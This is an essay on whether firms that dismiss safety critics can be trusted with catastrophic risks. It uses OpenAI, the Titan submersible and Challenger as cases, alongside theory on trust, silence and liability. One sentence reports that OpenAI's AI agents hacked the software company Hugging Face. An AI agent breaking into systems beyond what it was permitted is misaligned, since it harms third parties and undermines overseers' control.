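# Can firms whose leaders dismiss safety critics be trusted with catastrophic technological risk?

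## What it means to dismiss a safety critic, and to trust a firm

Nuclear reactors, passenger aircraft, offshore oil wells, laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens and the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems can all harm people who had no say in building them, and all have safety critics. A safety critic is anyone, inside or outside a firm, who says that its technology or conduct is more dangerous than its leaders claim. Some leaders take these critics seriously, some dismiss them, and a few punish them. How much can anyone infer from that treatment about whether the firm will manage a catastrophic risk well? If its leaders do not listen, what arrangements could protect everyone else?

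The facts of a firing can quickly become disputed. In October 2026, three safety researchers whom OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had just fired said it was punishing them for speaking out or for working with outside researchers. OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* includes both accounts.

### The argument

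People who distrust such firms rarely write their reasoning out. Written out, it runs something like this:

1. The leaders of a certain firm dismiss people who warn that its technology is dangerous.
2. When leaders dismiss warnings, the firm does not act on them, and employees who notice something stop bringing it up.
3. The technology carries a catastrophic risk, and nobody can learn to manage such a risk by trial and error.
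4. The firm must therefore act on warnings before anything goes badly wrong, and it will not.
5. So nobody should trust that firm with the technology.

A catastrophic risk is a chance of harm so large or irreversible that a firm cannot learn by letting it happen once. People usually handle danger by seeing what happens, limiting the damage and learning from it. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that this cannot work for hazards that could wipe out humanity or permanently cripple its prospects, because the first failure would leave no opportunity to learn. He also suspected that people's fear is badly calibrated to disasters no one has witnessed.

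Catastrophic risk is a wider category than Bostrom's. He put Chernobyl (the 1986 reactor explosion in Soviet Ukraine) and Bhopal (the 1984 gas leak from a pesticide plant in India) among the disasters that humanity has learned from by trial and error. This is fair for humanity as a whole, since other operators could study the accidents, but it didn't help the people of Bhopal.

The point about trial and error is easy to overstate, though. Engineers learn a lot from small failures, and a firm that never tried anything new would also miss changes that reduce existing hazards. OpenAI's leaders have reasoned this way. According to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024), they decided that the best way to make the technology safe was to release it widely so that its flaws would be found quickly. Early release teaches something useful if a chatbot's mistakes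 have the same causes as a loss of control over a far more capable system. Otherwise, a company can learn from small failures for years and still be unprepared for the large one.

When leaders dismiss safety critics, warnings may be ignored or never raised. These are separate claims that need separate evidence. An engineer may quietly fix a problem that the chief executive ignored. Employees may also stay silent in a firm whose leaders would have listened, because they saw what happened to a colleague who spoke up. This is known as a chilling effect. The harm from losing a warning depends on what the decision-maker would have done with it, which decision theory can express formally.

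The conclusion also leaves out a comparison with other firms. Keeping one firm away from a technology may leave it to a rival with more courteous leaders and worse engineers. But the largest problem with the argument is that people use "dismiss" and "trust" loosely.

### Rejecting, dismissing, discrediting, retaliating

Suppose a company stores liquefied gas near a town, and one of its engineers reports that a relief valve sticks in very cold weather.

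The chief executive might ask two engineers from another site to cool the valve to the town's record low temperature and open it two hundred times. It never sticks, so he sends her the results and leaves the valve in place. She may still think he is wrong, and she may be right, but he examined her claim before rejecting it. Firms have to do this all the time, because some warnings are mistaken and a company that acted on every one could not operate.

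Or he might reply that the valves have given no trouble in nine years and move on to the next item. He would then be dismissing the warning, which means setting it aside without answering its substance. This is easy to miss because his reply sounds like an answer. But if those nine winters were mild, they are no evidence of how the valves will perform in a cold one.

He might instead discredit her motives by telling the other managers that she wanted the safety director's job, did not get it and has been making trouble ever since. Even if all of that is true, the valve could still stick, and anyone can test it. Motive does matter when listeners have only the critic's word to go on, as with a conversation nobody else heard.

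Finally, a month after she writes to the safety regulator, the company might move her to a distant depot and cancel her bonus. If it does so because of the letter, this is retaliation, which means harming a person's job, pay or reputation because they raised a concern. The cause is hard to establish, because an employer can nearly always point to some other reason. Occasionally that reason is a good one, since raising a concern does not exempt anyone from ordinary workplace rules.

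Dismissal and retaliation can overlap, since attributing an engineer's warning to thwarted ambition also damages her reputation. But either can happen without the other. A leader can thank a critic warmly and do nothing, or he can test the valve she warned about, find that she was right, replace it, and still punish her for the embarrassment. The distinction matters because dismissal wastes the current warning, while retaliation is more likely to prevent the next one.

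Rejecting a warning and dismissing it can look the same to outsiders, because a leader who wants to ignore a warning can commission a review that is bound to find nothing. It helps to ask whether the reviewer could have reported that the critic was right without suffering for it, and whether the firm would then have changed course. Some warnings cannot be tested, such as the claim that a future AI system will slip out of human control. To examine a claim like that, a leader has to say which step of the argument fails, or what observation would change their mind. A leader who answered a critic fully last year is not dismissing him by declining to do it again, unless something has changed since.

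A leader who brushes aside a warning has dismissed it even if the warning later proves false, in which case he was lucky. Similar reasoning applies to the first atomic test. Before the test there was some concern that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have, but Bostrom still counts it as a risk because people have to act on the best estimate available at the time.

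### Insiders and outsiders, words and conduct

Critics inside a firm are in a different position from critics outside it. A whistleblower is an insider who discloses danger or wrongdoing to someone able to act, inside or outside the firm. The definition in the Council of Europe's *Recommendation CM/Rec(2014)7* (2014), which guides European governments on their national laws, covers information on any "threat or harm to the public interest", so the disclosure need not concern a crime. This matters for new technologies because the law may not yet forbid dangerous practices.

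Academics and campaigners who criticise a firm from outside, unlike whistleblowers, do not need its salary, but they usually cannot see its records. Much of what they know is public, so a journalist or regulator can still take the matter up if the firm ignores them. The gas engineer's measurements may exist nowhere else, so ignoring her can lose more information, and her employer has far more power to keep her quiet. Some outsiders do get to see internal records. KJZZ reports that OpenAI let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI risks, examine its records after the company's AI agents hacked the software company Hugging Face.

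A firm can also do more or less about safety than its leaders' public statements suggest. In May 2024 Jan Leike left OpenAI, where he had co-led the team working on long-term dangers from advanced AI. He wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Sam Altman, the chief executive, and Greg Brockman, the president, replied that safety work had to keep rising to match the stakes of each new model, and that it was fine if this delayed releases. The reply, which Axios quotes at some length, is not scornful. But Leike's statement is one departing executive's account, and the reply is largely a promise. Neither establishes the facts needed to judge whether OpenAI's leaders had dismissed his concerns, such as how much computing power his team asked for, how much it got, and why.

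A chief executive could mock "doomers" on stage while his engineers check every claim the doomers make. Public scorn is still some evidence about whether to trust the firm, if only because employees hear it and may conclude that raising concerns would hurt their careers. But it is weaker evidence than a record of how the firm handled particular warnings.

### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Philosophers distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from trustworthiness, which is a property of a person or organization. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, a trustworthy person must at least be competent and willing to do what others trust them to do. A firm is trustworthy with a hazard if it is actually disposed to manage the risk well, whatever anybody thinks of it. Dismissing critics bears on competence as well as willingness, because a well-meaning leader who never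 examines warnings will not know where the risk lies and so will manage it badly.

Trusting someone usually means trusting them to do a particular thing. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a neighbour whom you trust to water your plants but not to look after your daughter. Similarly, a company that keeps its customers' payment details secure has shown little about how it would handle a pathogen.

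Philosophers disagree about whether motives matter to trust. Annette Baier held that to trust someone is to rely on their goodwill. Katherine Hawley held that motives don't matter, and that behaving in accordance with one's commitments is enough to be trustworthy in some respect. Hawley's view seems to fit firms better, because a corporation's goodwill is obscure, while its safety commitments are often published and outsiders can at least try to find out whether it keeps them.

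Trust is easy to measure. In *What makes a Good Auditor?*, Onora O'Neill cites a 2007 British poll in which 90% of respondents said they generally trusted doctors to tell the truth and 18% said the same of journalists. Trustworthiness is much harder to measure, she argues, because untrustworthy people have to hide what they are, and those who can't do so fail. Soothing statements about safety are therefore weak evidence of trustworthiness, since a careless firm has as much reason to issue them as a careful one.

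Reliance requires less than trust. To rely on something is to plan on the assumption that it will happen, and we can do that even with people we watch and constrain. Yamagishi and Yamagishi, in *Trust and commitment in the United States and Japan*, drew a related distinction between trust and what they called assurance, the perception that the other party's incentives will lead it to cooperate.

Suppose the gas company's chief executive is as careless as his reply about the nine years suggests, but an inspector from the regulator works on the site. She reads the maintenance logs, hears directly from the engineers and can shut the plant within the hour. The townspeople then have some reason to rely on the plant but no reason to trust the man who runs it. Even if nobody should trust the firm, it does not follow that the firm should close.

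Whether a firm can be trusted then depends on its governance structure, the arrangement of boards, owners, rules, regulators and courts that determines who can overrule its leaders. Insiders sometimes doubt the checks that firms design for themselves. In June 2024, a group of current and former OpenAI employees wrote that AI companies have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight and that "bespoke structures of corporate governance" would not be enough to change this, according to NBC Los Angeles' *OpenAI reassigns top AI safety executive Aleksandr Madry*.

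A check on catastrophic risk also has to work before the accident, because a court cannot take more from a company than the company owns, which may be far less than the damage. The threat of a penalty deters people who think an accident might happen, but leaders who dismiss warnings think it won't, so the threat may do very little to restrain them. An inspector's power to close the plant is therefore more useful than the prospect of a lawsuit.

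Even with a strong check, somebody has to trust the inspector. O'Neill (2002), in *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, holds that all guarantees are incomplete and that the question of who will guard the guardians has no complete answer. O'Neill's lecture on auditors adds that accountability can make conduct worse, as when staff attend to a form instead of the patient. She also observes that when people cannot opt out of something, their compliance is poor evidence of trust. The families living next to the gas store cannot opt out of the risk, and nobody can opt out of a global hazard.

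### Why the evidence is indirect

Catastrophes are too rare for a count of them to show whether firms that dismiss critics are more dangerous. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a careful firm has a one in a thousand chance of causing a catastrophe each year and a careless firm has a one in a hundred chance. The careful firm would get through ten years without a catastrophe about 99% of the time, and the careless firm about 90% of the time. An observer who began by thinking a given firm equally likely to be careful or careless would, after ten years without a catastrophe, still put the chance that it is careless at about 48%, down from 50%.

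Researchers therefore study more frequent events, or events that happened elsewhere. Accident inquiries can reconstruct in great detail who warned whom and what happened to the warning. But governments convene them after disasters, and hardly anyone investigates the warnings that leaders ignored without consequence, so inquiries cannot show how often dismissal ends badly. Some researchers have instead selected hazardous organisations that did far better than expected, which has the opposite bias.

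Large accidents are rare, so statistical studies measure more common things, such as whether employees speak up, how much they think their firm values safety (its safety climate) and how often people get hurt. Most of those injuries are falls, cuts and burns, and a plant can be good at preventing burned hands while a pressure vessel corrodes. Experience in nuclear power and aviation is more relevant to large accidents, but both industries had decades of accidents to learn from and now work under regulators with real powers. Biological weapons programmes and pathogen laboratories could do harm closer to the scale of a technological catastrophe, but much of their record is secret.

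Many people now have AI companies in mind when they ask this question. Only a handful of companies lead the field, their history is short, and much of what outsiders know comes from the companies themselves or from people who left them on bad terms. Statutes and corporate charters are easier to obtain. Outsiders can learn from them who is entitled to overrule a chief executive, but not whether that person would do so when needed.

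The worst risks have no precedent, so any inference about them has to rely on analogy, which is only as good as the likeness between the cases. A sticking valve, a reactor and an AI system might share a particular way of failing, in which someone knew about the danger but the person who could have stopped it either never found out or was not moved to act.

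## Theory: why the treatment of warnings matters, and when it does not

A warning helps a firm only if it changes what somebody does. To see how much it can help, suppose a company launches rockets over an inhabited coast, and one launch in 100 has a flaw that would cause a catastrophe. Staff raise concerns before 60% of the flawed launches. They also raise concerns before 10% of the sound ones, because honest engineers sometimes worry about parts that turn out to be fine.

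Bayes' rule, the formula in probability theory for revising an estimate in the light of new evidence, gives the chance of a flaw once staff have warned:

(0.60 × 0.01) / (0.60 × 0.01 + 0.10 × 0.99) ≈ 0.057

Out of 10,000 launches, 100 have the flaw. Staff flag 60 of those and 990 of the sound ones, so 60 of the 1,050 warnings, or 5.7%, are right. Now suppose the company punishes a few of the people who warned, and fear halves the rates at which staff flag flawed and sound launches.

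| | Flawed launches | Sound launches | Chance of a flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff warn | 60 | 990 | 5.7% |
| Staff stay silent | 40 | 8,910 | 0.45% |
| Staff warn, after fear halves both rates | 30 | 495 | 5.7% |
| Staff stay silent, after fear halves both rates | 70 | 9,405 | 0.74% |

A launch that draws a warning still has a 5.7% chance of being flawed, because fear reduced true and false alarms in the same proportion. A leader who judges only the warnings that reach him will notice no change in their quality. But staff now catch half as many flaws, and a launch that draws no warning is nearly two-thirds more likely to be flawed than before.

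### When it pays to heed a warning

Suppose delaying a launch for an inspection costs C, the inspection always finds the flaw, and a catastrophe costs L. After a warning, launching on time carries an expected loss of 0.057 × L. Delay is cheaper when this loss exceeds C, or when a catastrophe costs more than about 17.5 times as much as the delay. If inspectors found only half the flaws, the threshold would be about 35 times the cost of delay.

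Suppose a catastrophe is 50 times as bad as a delay. Over 10,000 launches, a company that ignores every warning has 100 catastrophes, a loss equivalent to 5,000 delays. If it heeds every warning, it has 1,050 delays and 40 catastrophes, for a total loss of 3,050. If fear halves the number of warnings and the company heeds the rest, the total is 4,025, so it loses half the benefit of listening. A leader who ignores every warning loses 5,000 whether or not he frightens his staff, so intimidation adds nothing to the loss unless one of them would otherwise have gone to someone else who could stop the launch.

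Warnings also lose their influence when a catastrophe would be far worse than a delay. Before employees become afraid to object, about one in 224 launches that draw no objection has the flaw. So if a catastrophe is more than 224 times as bad as a delay, the company should inspect every launch, whether or not anyone objects. Many catastrophic risks may belong in this range. Inspectors would then use warnings mainly to decide where to look, and a leader who launched without inspecting would be reckless even if he had no critics.

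No real firm knows these rates, but the example shows which facts matter: how much more often staff warn about real flaws than imaginary ones, how bad a mistake would be, and whether the person in charge would change course.

### Leaving and speaking up

Organisations can lose warnings for reasons other than fear. In *Exit, Voice and Loyalty*, the economist Albert Hirschman (1970) distinguished two responses to an organisation that is going wrong. People can leave (exit) or stay and try to change it (voice). Loyalty can lead them to choose voice, but exit can undermine voice if the people who care most about quality leave. Hirschman thought this had happened to Nigeria's railways and to public schools, where voice was "fatally weakened".

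Something similar could happen at the rocket company. Suppose the engineers who are best at spotting real flaws can also find other jobs most easily, and they resign after seeing their warnings ignored. The remaining staff catch 30% of flaws but raise as many false alarms as before. A warning now means only a 2.9% chance of a flaw, so heeding it is worthwhile only if a catastrophe is at least 34 times as bad as a delay. The leader can truthfully say that his critics are less reliable than they used to be, but this is because his dismissals drove the best ones away.

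People can still have influence after they resign, though. Hirschman contrasted immigrants, who soon stop caring about the communities they left, with émigrés, who fight from outside. Jan Leike, who criticised OpenAI publicly as he left, acted more like an émigré. How much a departure like his helps depends on whether anyone outside can act on it. A lack of resignations is poor evidence that staff are content, since people may stay out of loyalty or because they need the salary.

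### Why employees say nothing

The management scholars Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken use "organisational silence" to mean a widespread reluctance among employees to raise problems. In *Sounds of Silence*, they trace it to top managers' fear of negative feedback and to managers' tacit beliefs about their staff. Managers often ignore bad news, call it inaccurate or attack the credibility of whoever brought it. They find it more threatening, and less believable, when it comes from a subordinate. Many also assume that employees are self-interested, that management knows best, and that agreement is a sign of a healthy organisation.

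These beliefs can become self-fulfilling. A manager who thinks staff object to a plan only because it threatens their jobs will stop asking for their opinion. Staff who feel shut out then become less committed, which seems to confirm his view of them. He may also take their silence as agreement. At the rocket company, he would be reassured by silence just as it became weaker evidence of safety.

Morrison and Milliken cite a survey of 845 line managers in which only 29% of first-level supervisors thought their organisation encouraged people to express opinions openly. They also found that 85% of the working business students they interviewed had at some time felt unable to raise a concern. A single occasion was enough to count toward the 85%, and neither figure measures whether the silence did any damage.

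An engineer who keeps quiet may be making a reasonable choice. *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin, 2003) points out that silence can make sense to someone who expects a manager to react badly and then make their job harder. The engineer would suffer most of the harm from speaking up, while the benefit of avoiding an accident would go mainly to other people.

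Employees can also wrongly conclude that a firm punishes critics. Morrison and Milliken describe someone who voices dissent and soon afterwards misses a promotion. Colleagues assume that the dissent was the reason, and the story spreads until everyone believes that the firm punishes critics, although the other candidate may have been better. A chilling effect can therefore take hold in a firm that never retaliated against anyone, so widespread silence does not prove retaliation. The effect also does not lift as soon as a leader changes their mind, because employees who have learned to distrust a system tend to be cynical about attempts to repair it. Morrison and Milliken suggest rewarding people who bring sensitive information, creating anonymous channels and, where silence has become entrenched, bringing in new top managers.

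Staff can fall silent even when they are not afraid to speak. They may grow so used to a defect that it no longer seems worth mentioning, a process that accident researchers call the normalisation of deviance.

### Accidents that nobody could have warned about

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that in some systems a major accident is almost inevitable. *Normal Accidents* (2019), a summary of his book by the US health-care research agency AHRQ, names two conditions that make such an accident more likely over time, whatever anyone does to increase safety. One is complexity, where no single person can foresee how the parts will interact. The other is tight coupling, where one step follows another too quickly for anyone to intervene.

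An engineer can warn about a sticking valve, but she can't warn that it will stick on the same night that a gauge fails and a contractor reroutes a pipe if nobody has imagined that combination. In the rocket example, Perrow's flaws are those where staff warn about flawed launches hardly more often than about sound ones. If they warned about 12% of flawed launches and 10% of sound ones, a warning would raise the chance of a flaw from 1% to only 1.2%, so it would make little difference whether the leader listened. Perrow's theory is a reason to worry about the technology itself, and handing it to a firm with more attentive leaders would not help much.

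High-reliability theory is more hopeful. Its proponents studied organisations that run hazardous operations with few serious failures, such as air traffic control. *High reliability organizations* (2019), a blog post, quotes the political scientist Scott Sagan, who describes them as believing that good design and management can make up for the failings of the people in an organisation. One condition they list is that leaders place a high priority on safety. If they are right, leaders who scorn warnings fail to meet a condition for running hazardous operations safely.

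But Sagan notes that these conclusions come from a small number of studies. Researchers who look mainly at organisations that succeeded cannot tell whether organisations that failed had the same features. Putting a high priority on safety is also different from being polite to critics.

Some engineers think neither theory is adequate. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) hold that organisational factors play a role in almost all accidents, which suggests that management matters even in complex systems. But Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, argue that the high-reliability findings have limited use for complex, high-risk systems. One of their worries is that front-line workers who improvise may not understand the whole system. Front-line workers who give warnings may not understand it either, so a technician who correctly notices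 that a part is behaving oddly may still misjudge whether it is dangerous.

### Firms that cannot pay for the harm they cause

The argument so far assumes that the leader weighs the whole cost of a catastrophe, but a firm may have no financial reason to do so. A party is judgment-proof if it cannot pay what a court orders it to pay, and Steven Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) shows how this affects its behaviour. An injurer with $30,000 will treat a $100,000 liability exactly like a $30,000 one, because it loses everything either way.

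Suppose that a delay costs the rocket company $10 million, a catastrophe would do $10 billion of damage, and the company has assets of $100 million. After a warning, the expected damage from launching is about $570 million, so the company ought to delay. But the company can lose at most $100 million, and a 5.7% chance of losing that is an expected loss of $5.7 million, less than the cost of the delay. Leaders who care only about money will therefore launch, even if they listened carefully to the engineer, believed her and thanked her. The threshold of 17.5 now applies to the company's assets, so a company worth less than 17.5 times the cost of a delay has no financial reason to heed the warning, however bad the catastrophe.

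According to Shavell, a firm that cannot pay for all the harm it might cause takes too little care and also takes up activities it should avoid. His example is an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars in losses. He argued that the care problem is less severe under a negligence rule, which makes firms liable only if they were careless, because a firm that takes proper care avoids liability altogether. MacMinn's *On the Judgment Proof Problem* qualifies this by showing that if precautions cost money, as they usually do, strict liability (paying for any harm one causes, careless or not) can lead to more care than negligence does.

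Insurance could make a firm account for harm it could not pay for itself, but a judgment-proof firm has little reason to buy it. If the injurer with $30,000 bought $100,000 of cover, seven-tenths of the premium would go towards losses it would never have borne. Governments can make insurance compulsory, which would give the insurer a reason to take the engineer seriously even if the chief executive did not. This works if the insurer can see how careful the firm is and charge accordingly. Otherwise it can backfire. Shavell imagines a utility worth $200 million that has to carry a $1 billion policy and then skimps on inspections because the insurer will pay. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, adds that both minimum asset requirements and compulsory insurance can shut out firms with few assets that ought to be allowed to operate.

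Shavell also considered direct safety regulation and criminal penalties. Regulation depends on the regulator's ability to write suitable rules, while criminal penalties can threaten managers with prison when the firm has too little to lose. His model leaves out conscience and reputation, and many executives would delay a launch because they did not want to kill anyone. Still, the problem gets worse as the possible harm grows, and no company could pay for a global catastrophe.

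### The case for leaders who dismiss critics

In the rocket example, 990 of the 1,050 warnings concern sound launches, so a leader who calls a warning a false alarm will be right 94% of the time. Ignoring warnings is still a mistake if a catastrophe costs 50 times as much as a delay. Experience may not correct him, because there is a better than even chance that ten warnings in a row will all be false alarms. A leader who says that the doomsayers have always been wrong may be reporting his experience accurately but drawing the wrong conclusion from it.

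Some critics have interests of their own, such as a grievance, a rival product or a campaign that needs donations. If they raised the false-alarm rate from 10% to 40%, the chance of a flaw after a warning would fall to only 1.5%. The leader would then be justified in heeding fewer warnings, but he would need to know that the rate had risen, whereas the managers Morrison and Milliken describe simply assume it has.

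Leaders may also know things that critics don't. Suppose the company has already run a test that cuts the chance of a flaw from one in 100 to one in 1,000. The same warning then raises it to 0.6%, and delay is worthwhile only if a catastrophe would be at least about 168 times as bad as the delay. This is a good reason to proceed if the test was for the flaw the critic is worried about, and the leader can usually explain it. If he says he has seen the data but neither shows it to the critic nor lets anyone else check it, others have to take his word for it.

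Heeding every warning also does harm. Catching 60 flaws takes 1,050 delays, and if the rocket carried something like a weather satellite that warns of cyclones, the delays could also lead to deaths. Staff might also start raising doubts routinely to protect themselves from blame, until warnings carried almost no information. Dekker and Pitzer (2015), who study workplace safety, argue that bureaucracy can have side effects that undermine an organisation's own aims, and that safety management is prone to this. They consider it a myth that safety is organisations' highest priority. Firms exist to produce something, and a leader who admits that he trades safety against other goals may just be more candid than his competitors.

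Praise for critics can be cheap talk, the economists' term for statements that are easy to make and do not bind the speaker. Morrison and Milliken observe that managers everywhere praise open communication while silence persists. Suppose, with invented figures again, that 95% of careful firms and 85% of careless ones say they welcome criticism, and that leaders of the rest openly scorn critics. Someone who first thought a firm equally likely to be careful or careless would put the chance that it is careful at 53% after hearing it welcome criticism, and at 25% after hearing its leaders scorn critics. Scorn would be more informative because it is rarer, although it would reveal much less if it mostly reflected a leader's temperament or politics. A firm's spending on checking warnings is harder to fake than praise or scorn.

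### Which premises survive

Only a firm's record can show whether its leaders dismiss people who warn them. Theory offers a believable account of how dismissal could silence employees, but how often this happens and how much harm it does have to be measured. The claim that the firm will not act on warnings is weaker, because it assumes that nobody below or above the leader can act instead.

If nobody can learn from a catastrophe by letting it happen, the firm has to act beforehand, but the argument puts too much weight on warnings. When the potential loss is large enough, the firm has to inspect without waiting for anyone to object, and the accidents that worried Perrow may come without warning.

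The conclusion that nobody should trust the firm is therefore too strong as it stands. If two firms are otherwise alike, the one whose leaders dismiss warnings is riskier to trust. That doesn't make the other one safe, since its leaders could examine every warning carefully and still take risks whose losses would fall on others.

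## Accident inquiries: what happened when leaders overruled warnings

Official inquiries can often make witnesses testify and companies hand over emails, so they are a good source on what happened to a particular warning. The inquiries most relevant to firms that dismiss critics concern the Titan, a submersible that imploded on 18 June 2023 while descending to the wreck of the Titanic. All five people on board died, including the pilot, Stockton Rush, chief executive of OceanGate, which built and operated the submersible.

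### The Titan submersible

Submersibles that carry people to great depths usually have a spherical hull of steel or titanium. OceanGate instead made the Titan's hull by gluing a carbon-fibre cylinder between titanium ends. It also never had the submersible classed, meaning certified by an independent society that checks vessels against engineering rules.

David Lochridge, OceanGate's director of marine operations, first complained to executives verbally about the Titan's safety. He alleged in a court filing, quoted by Law & Crime, that they ignored him. In January 2018 he raised his concerns again with Rush, who asked him to inspect the vessel, according to the BBC's *Oceangate's Titan whistleblower*. Asking for an inspection was what a careful leader should have done at that point.

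Lochridge's findings, dated 18 January, appear in OceanGate's *Cyclops 2 Quality Control Inspection Report* (2018), which uses an earlier name for the Titan. He noted that he could not examine the outside of the hull because the engineers had already coated it. But the ends they had trimmed off the cylinder contained visible voids and delamination (separation between layers of the material). He warned that repeated dives could fatigue the bonds between the layers, particularly in a flawed hull. He wanted OceanGate to scan the hull and its glued joints before anyone dived in it, and to test it under pressure with nobody inside. He also recorded that the engineering director had refused to give him the pressure-test results for the viewport. He explained that his earlier concerns "have been dismissed on several occasions" (quoted by WMEX) and that he wanted an official record.

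Lochridge sent the report to all the company's directors. The next day Rush and several others met with him, and OceanGate fired him immediately afterwards. He later alleged that managers had told him no equipment could scan the hull, and that the company would rely on sensors that listened for breaking fibres during a dive. This plan responded to his concern, but nobody had shown that the sensors would give the crew enough time to escape.

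He complained of retaliation to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety agency. Emails in the U.S. Coast Guard's *OSHA Emails and Attachments* show that an official was trying to arrange a first interview by 7 February. In March OceanGate asked him to drop the complaint and pay $10,000 towards its legal costs, and in July it sued him and his wife, according to *Oceangate's Titan whistleblower*. ABC News reported that the company accused him of giving confidential information to OSHA and of making a "false report" that it had fired him for whistleblowing. The two sides settled that November, so no court decided whose account was right.

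Outsiders warned Rush too. The document library of the U.S. Coast Guard's *Titan Submersible Marine Board of Investigation* includes a letter to OceanGate dated 27 March 2018 under the name of the Marine Technology Society, a professional body. More than three dozen specialists signed it, warning that OceanGate's experimental approach could end in catastrophe and urging the company to have the Titan independently tested and classed. Will Kohnen, who chaired the society's submersibles committee, later told reporters that Rush had telephoned him and complained that industry standards stifled innovation. Rob McCallum, an expedition leader, had also urged Rush to get the Titan certified. In an email that McCallum later released, Rush complained of "baseless cries" that he was going to kill someone and called them a personal insult.

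OceanGate made a reasoned public case in a 2019 blog post, which the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Marine transportation safety investigation report M23A0169* quotes. The company argued that classing societies take years to approve designs for which no standards exist, and that educating outsiders about every innovation before testing it was "an anathema to rapid innovation". It added that operator error causes most marine accidents. The complaint about delay was fair, but the point about accidents wasn't, because independent checks are one reason that hulls rarely fail, and the Titan's hull had not had them.

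#### How good the warnings were

The hull Lochridge inspected never went to the Titanic. OceanGate found damage in it in 2019 and built a replacement, which had similar flaws and later imploded. Canadian investigators found wavy layers and pores in the replacement's carbon fibre, and learned that OceanGate had cut fibres by grinding down raised areas during manufacture. They concluded that damage had probably built up with each dive until the hull gave way, which is close to the fatigue Lochridge described. He had also worried about the viewport, but the wreckage suggested that it had not failed.

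The Titan's hull also showed warning signs. On 15 July 2022, people inside heard a loud bang as the submersible was surfacing. Four days later a strain gauge, which measures how much the hull deforms under pressure, gave abnormal readings. OceanGate did not take the hull apart, as a thorough inspection would have required. In *NTSB Report on the Titan Loss* (2025), a message to a system-safety mailing list, the engineer Peter Ladkin cited the 15 July dive, eight dives before the last, as a clear sign of delamination.

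OceanGate's earlier treatment of critics probably mattered most because it drove experts away. According to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada, experts at the company met resistance when they raised risks, and some left because of it. By 2023 the company lacked people with expertise in engineering and marine operations, and the board thought it likely that nobody who remained knew enough to see the extent of the danger. Hirschman's worry that the people who care most about quality leave first seems to have come true at OceanGate.

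Rush also seemed to have experience on his side. By OceanGate's count, 13 of the Titan's 33 dives in 2021 and 2022 reached the depth of the wreck. A safe return is some evidence that the next dive will be safe too, provided the hull is as strong as before. But if dives damage the hull, each one also uses up part of its life. Based on the lowest strength the Canadian laboratory measured, the Titan could have used more than 82% of its fatigue life before its final dive.

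A judgment-proof firm takes risks because others will bear most of the loss, but Rush was in the pilot's seat and risked his own life too. Someone who sincerely believes that his critics are wrong can be as dangerous as someone who doesn't care.

#### What the inquiries blamed

The US Coast Guard's *Report of the Marine Board of Investigation* (2025) names OceanGate's failure to follow established engineering protocols as the primary cause of the Titan submersible's implosion. Most of its eight main causal factors concern how the company designed, built, tested and monitored the hull. The seventh is a "toxic workplace environment" in which the firing of senior staff, and the threat of more firings, discouraged people from raising safety concerns. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Hull Failure and Implosion of Submersible Titan* (2025) also emphasises engineering, listing an inadequate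 engineering process as its first safety issue. Neither agency treated the silencing of critics as a sufficient explanation, and a firm that encouraged criticism could still have built a bad hull.

Canadian investigators put more weight on Rush's power. They thought risk assessment at OceanGate reflected his view of the world, and that groupthink and a habit of discounting contrary evidence made this worse. But they said concentrated power does not automatically harm safety, because a dominant owner can still seek out experts who disagree.

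OceanGate had safety procedures. Anyone on an expedition could call a five-minute pause, and the mission director was supposed to cancel a dive after three serious problems, called "strikes". The last dive scored 35 on the risk form, and only a score above 48 counted as a strike. The U.S. Coast Guard found large gaps between what the company wrote down and what it did.

Public authorities also missed chances to step in. The Coast Guard found that OSHA did not investigate in time, and that early intervention might have led OceanGate to comply with regulations or give up the Titanic dives. In July 2021 an observer from Canada's fisheries department joined an expedition and reported to the department that the Titan was uncertified, used an unusual material and had no insurance. Transport Canada, the regulator that could have used this report, had no process for getting it. According to Michigan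 Public (2025), investigators thought Rush would probably have faced criminal charges if he had lived.

### Challenger

Few of the people who overruled the engineers before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger were as scornful as Rush, and scholars still disagree about what went wrong. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The rubber O-rings meant to seal a joint in one of its solid rocket boosters had failed in the cold, letting hot gas leak through.

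After the coldest launch to date, in January 1985, engineers at the booster maker Morton Thiokol found that gas had blown past the first of a joint's two seals. In July one of them, Roger Boisjoly, warned his managers in a memo that the joint could cause loss of life. On the evening before the Challenger launch, with freezing weather forecast, Thiokol advised NASA by teleconference not to launch if the joints were below 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the January 1985 flight.

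Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, asked whether Thiokol expected him to wait until April. His colleague George Hardy said he was appalled by the contractor's recommendation not to launch, but would not go against it. Thiokol's managers then left the call to confer. The most senior of them, Jerald Mason, told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers approved the launch without the engineers' support. The NASA officials with the final say never heard about the argument.

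President Reagan appointed a commission under William Rogers, a former secretary of state, to investigate the Challenger accident. The Rogers Commission's 1986 report called the decision-making flawed and concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position, against their engineers' views, to accommodate a major customer. In the commission's account, managers blocked a sound warning, and NASA's top officials would probably not have launched if they had known all the facts.

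A House committee reviewed the same evidence that year and disagreed. It thought the underlying problem was bad technical decisions rather than poor communication, because the senior people at NASA and Thiokol who made those decisions had known about the joint for years.

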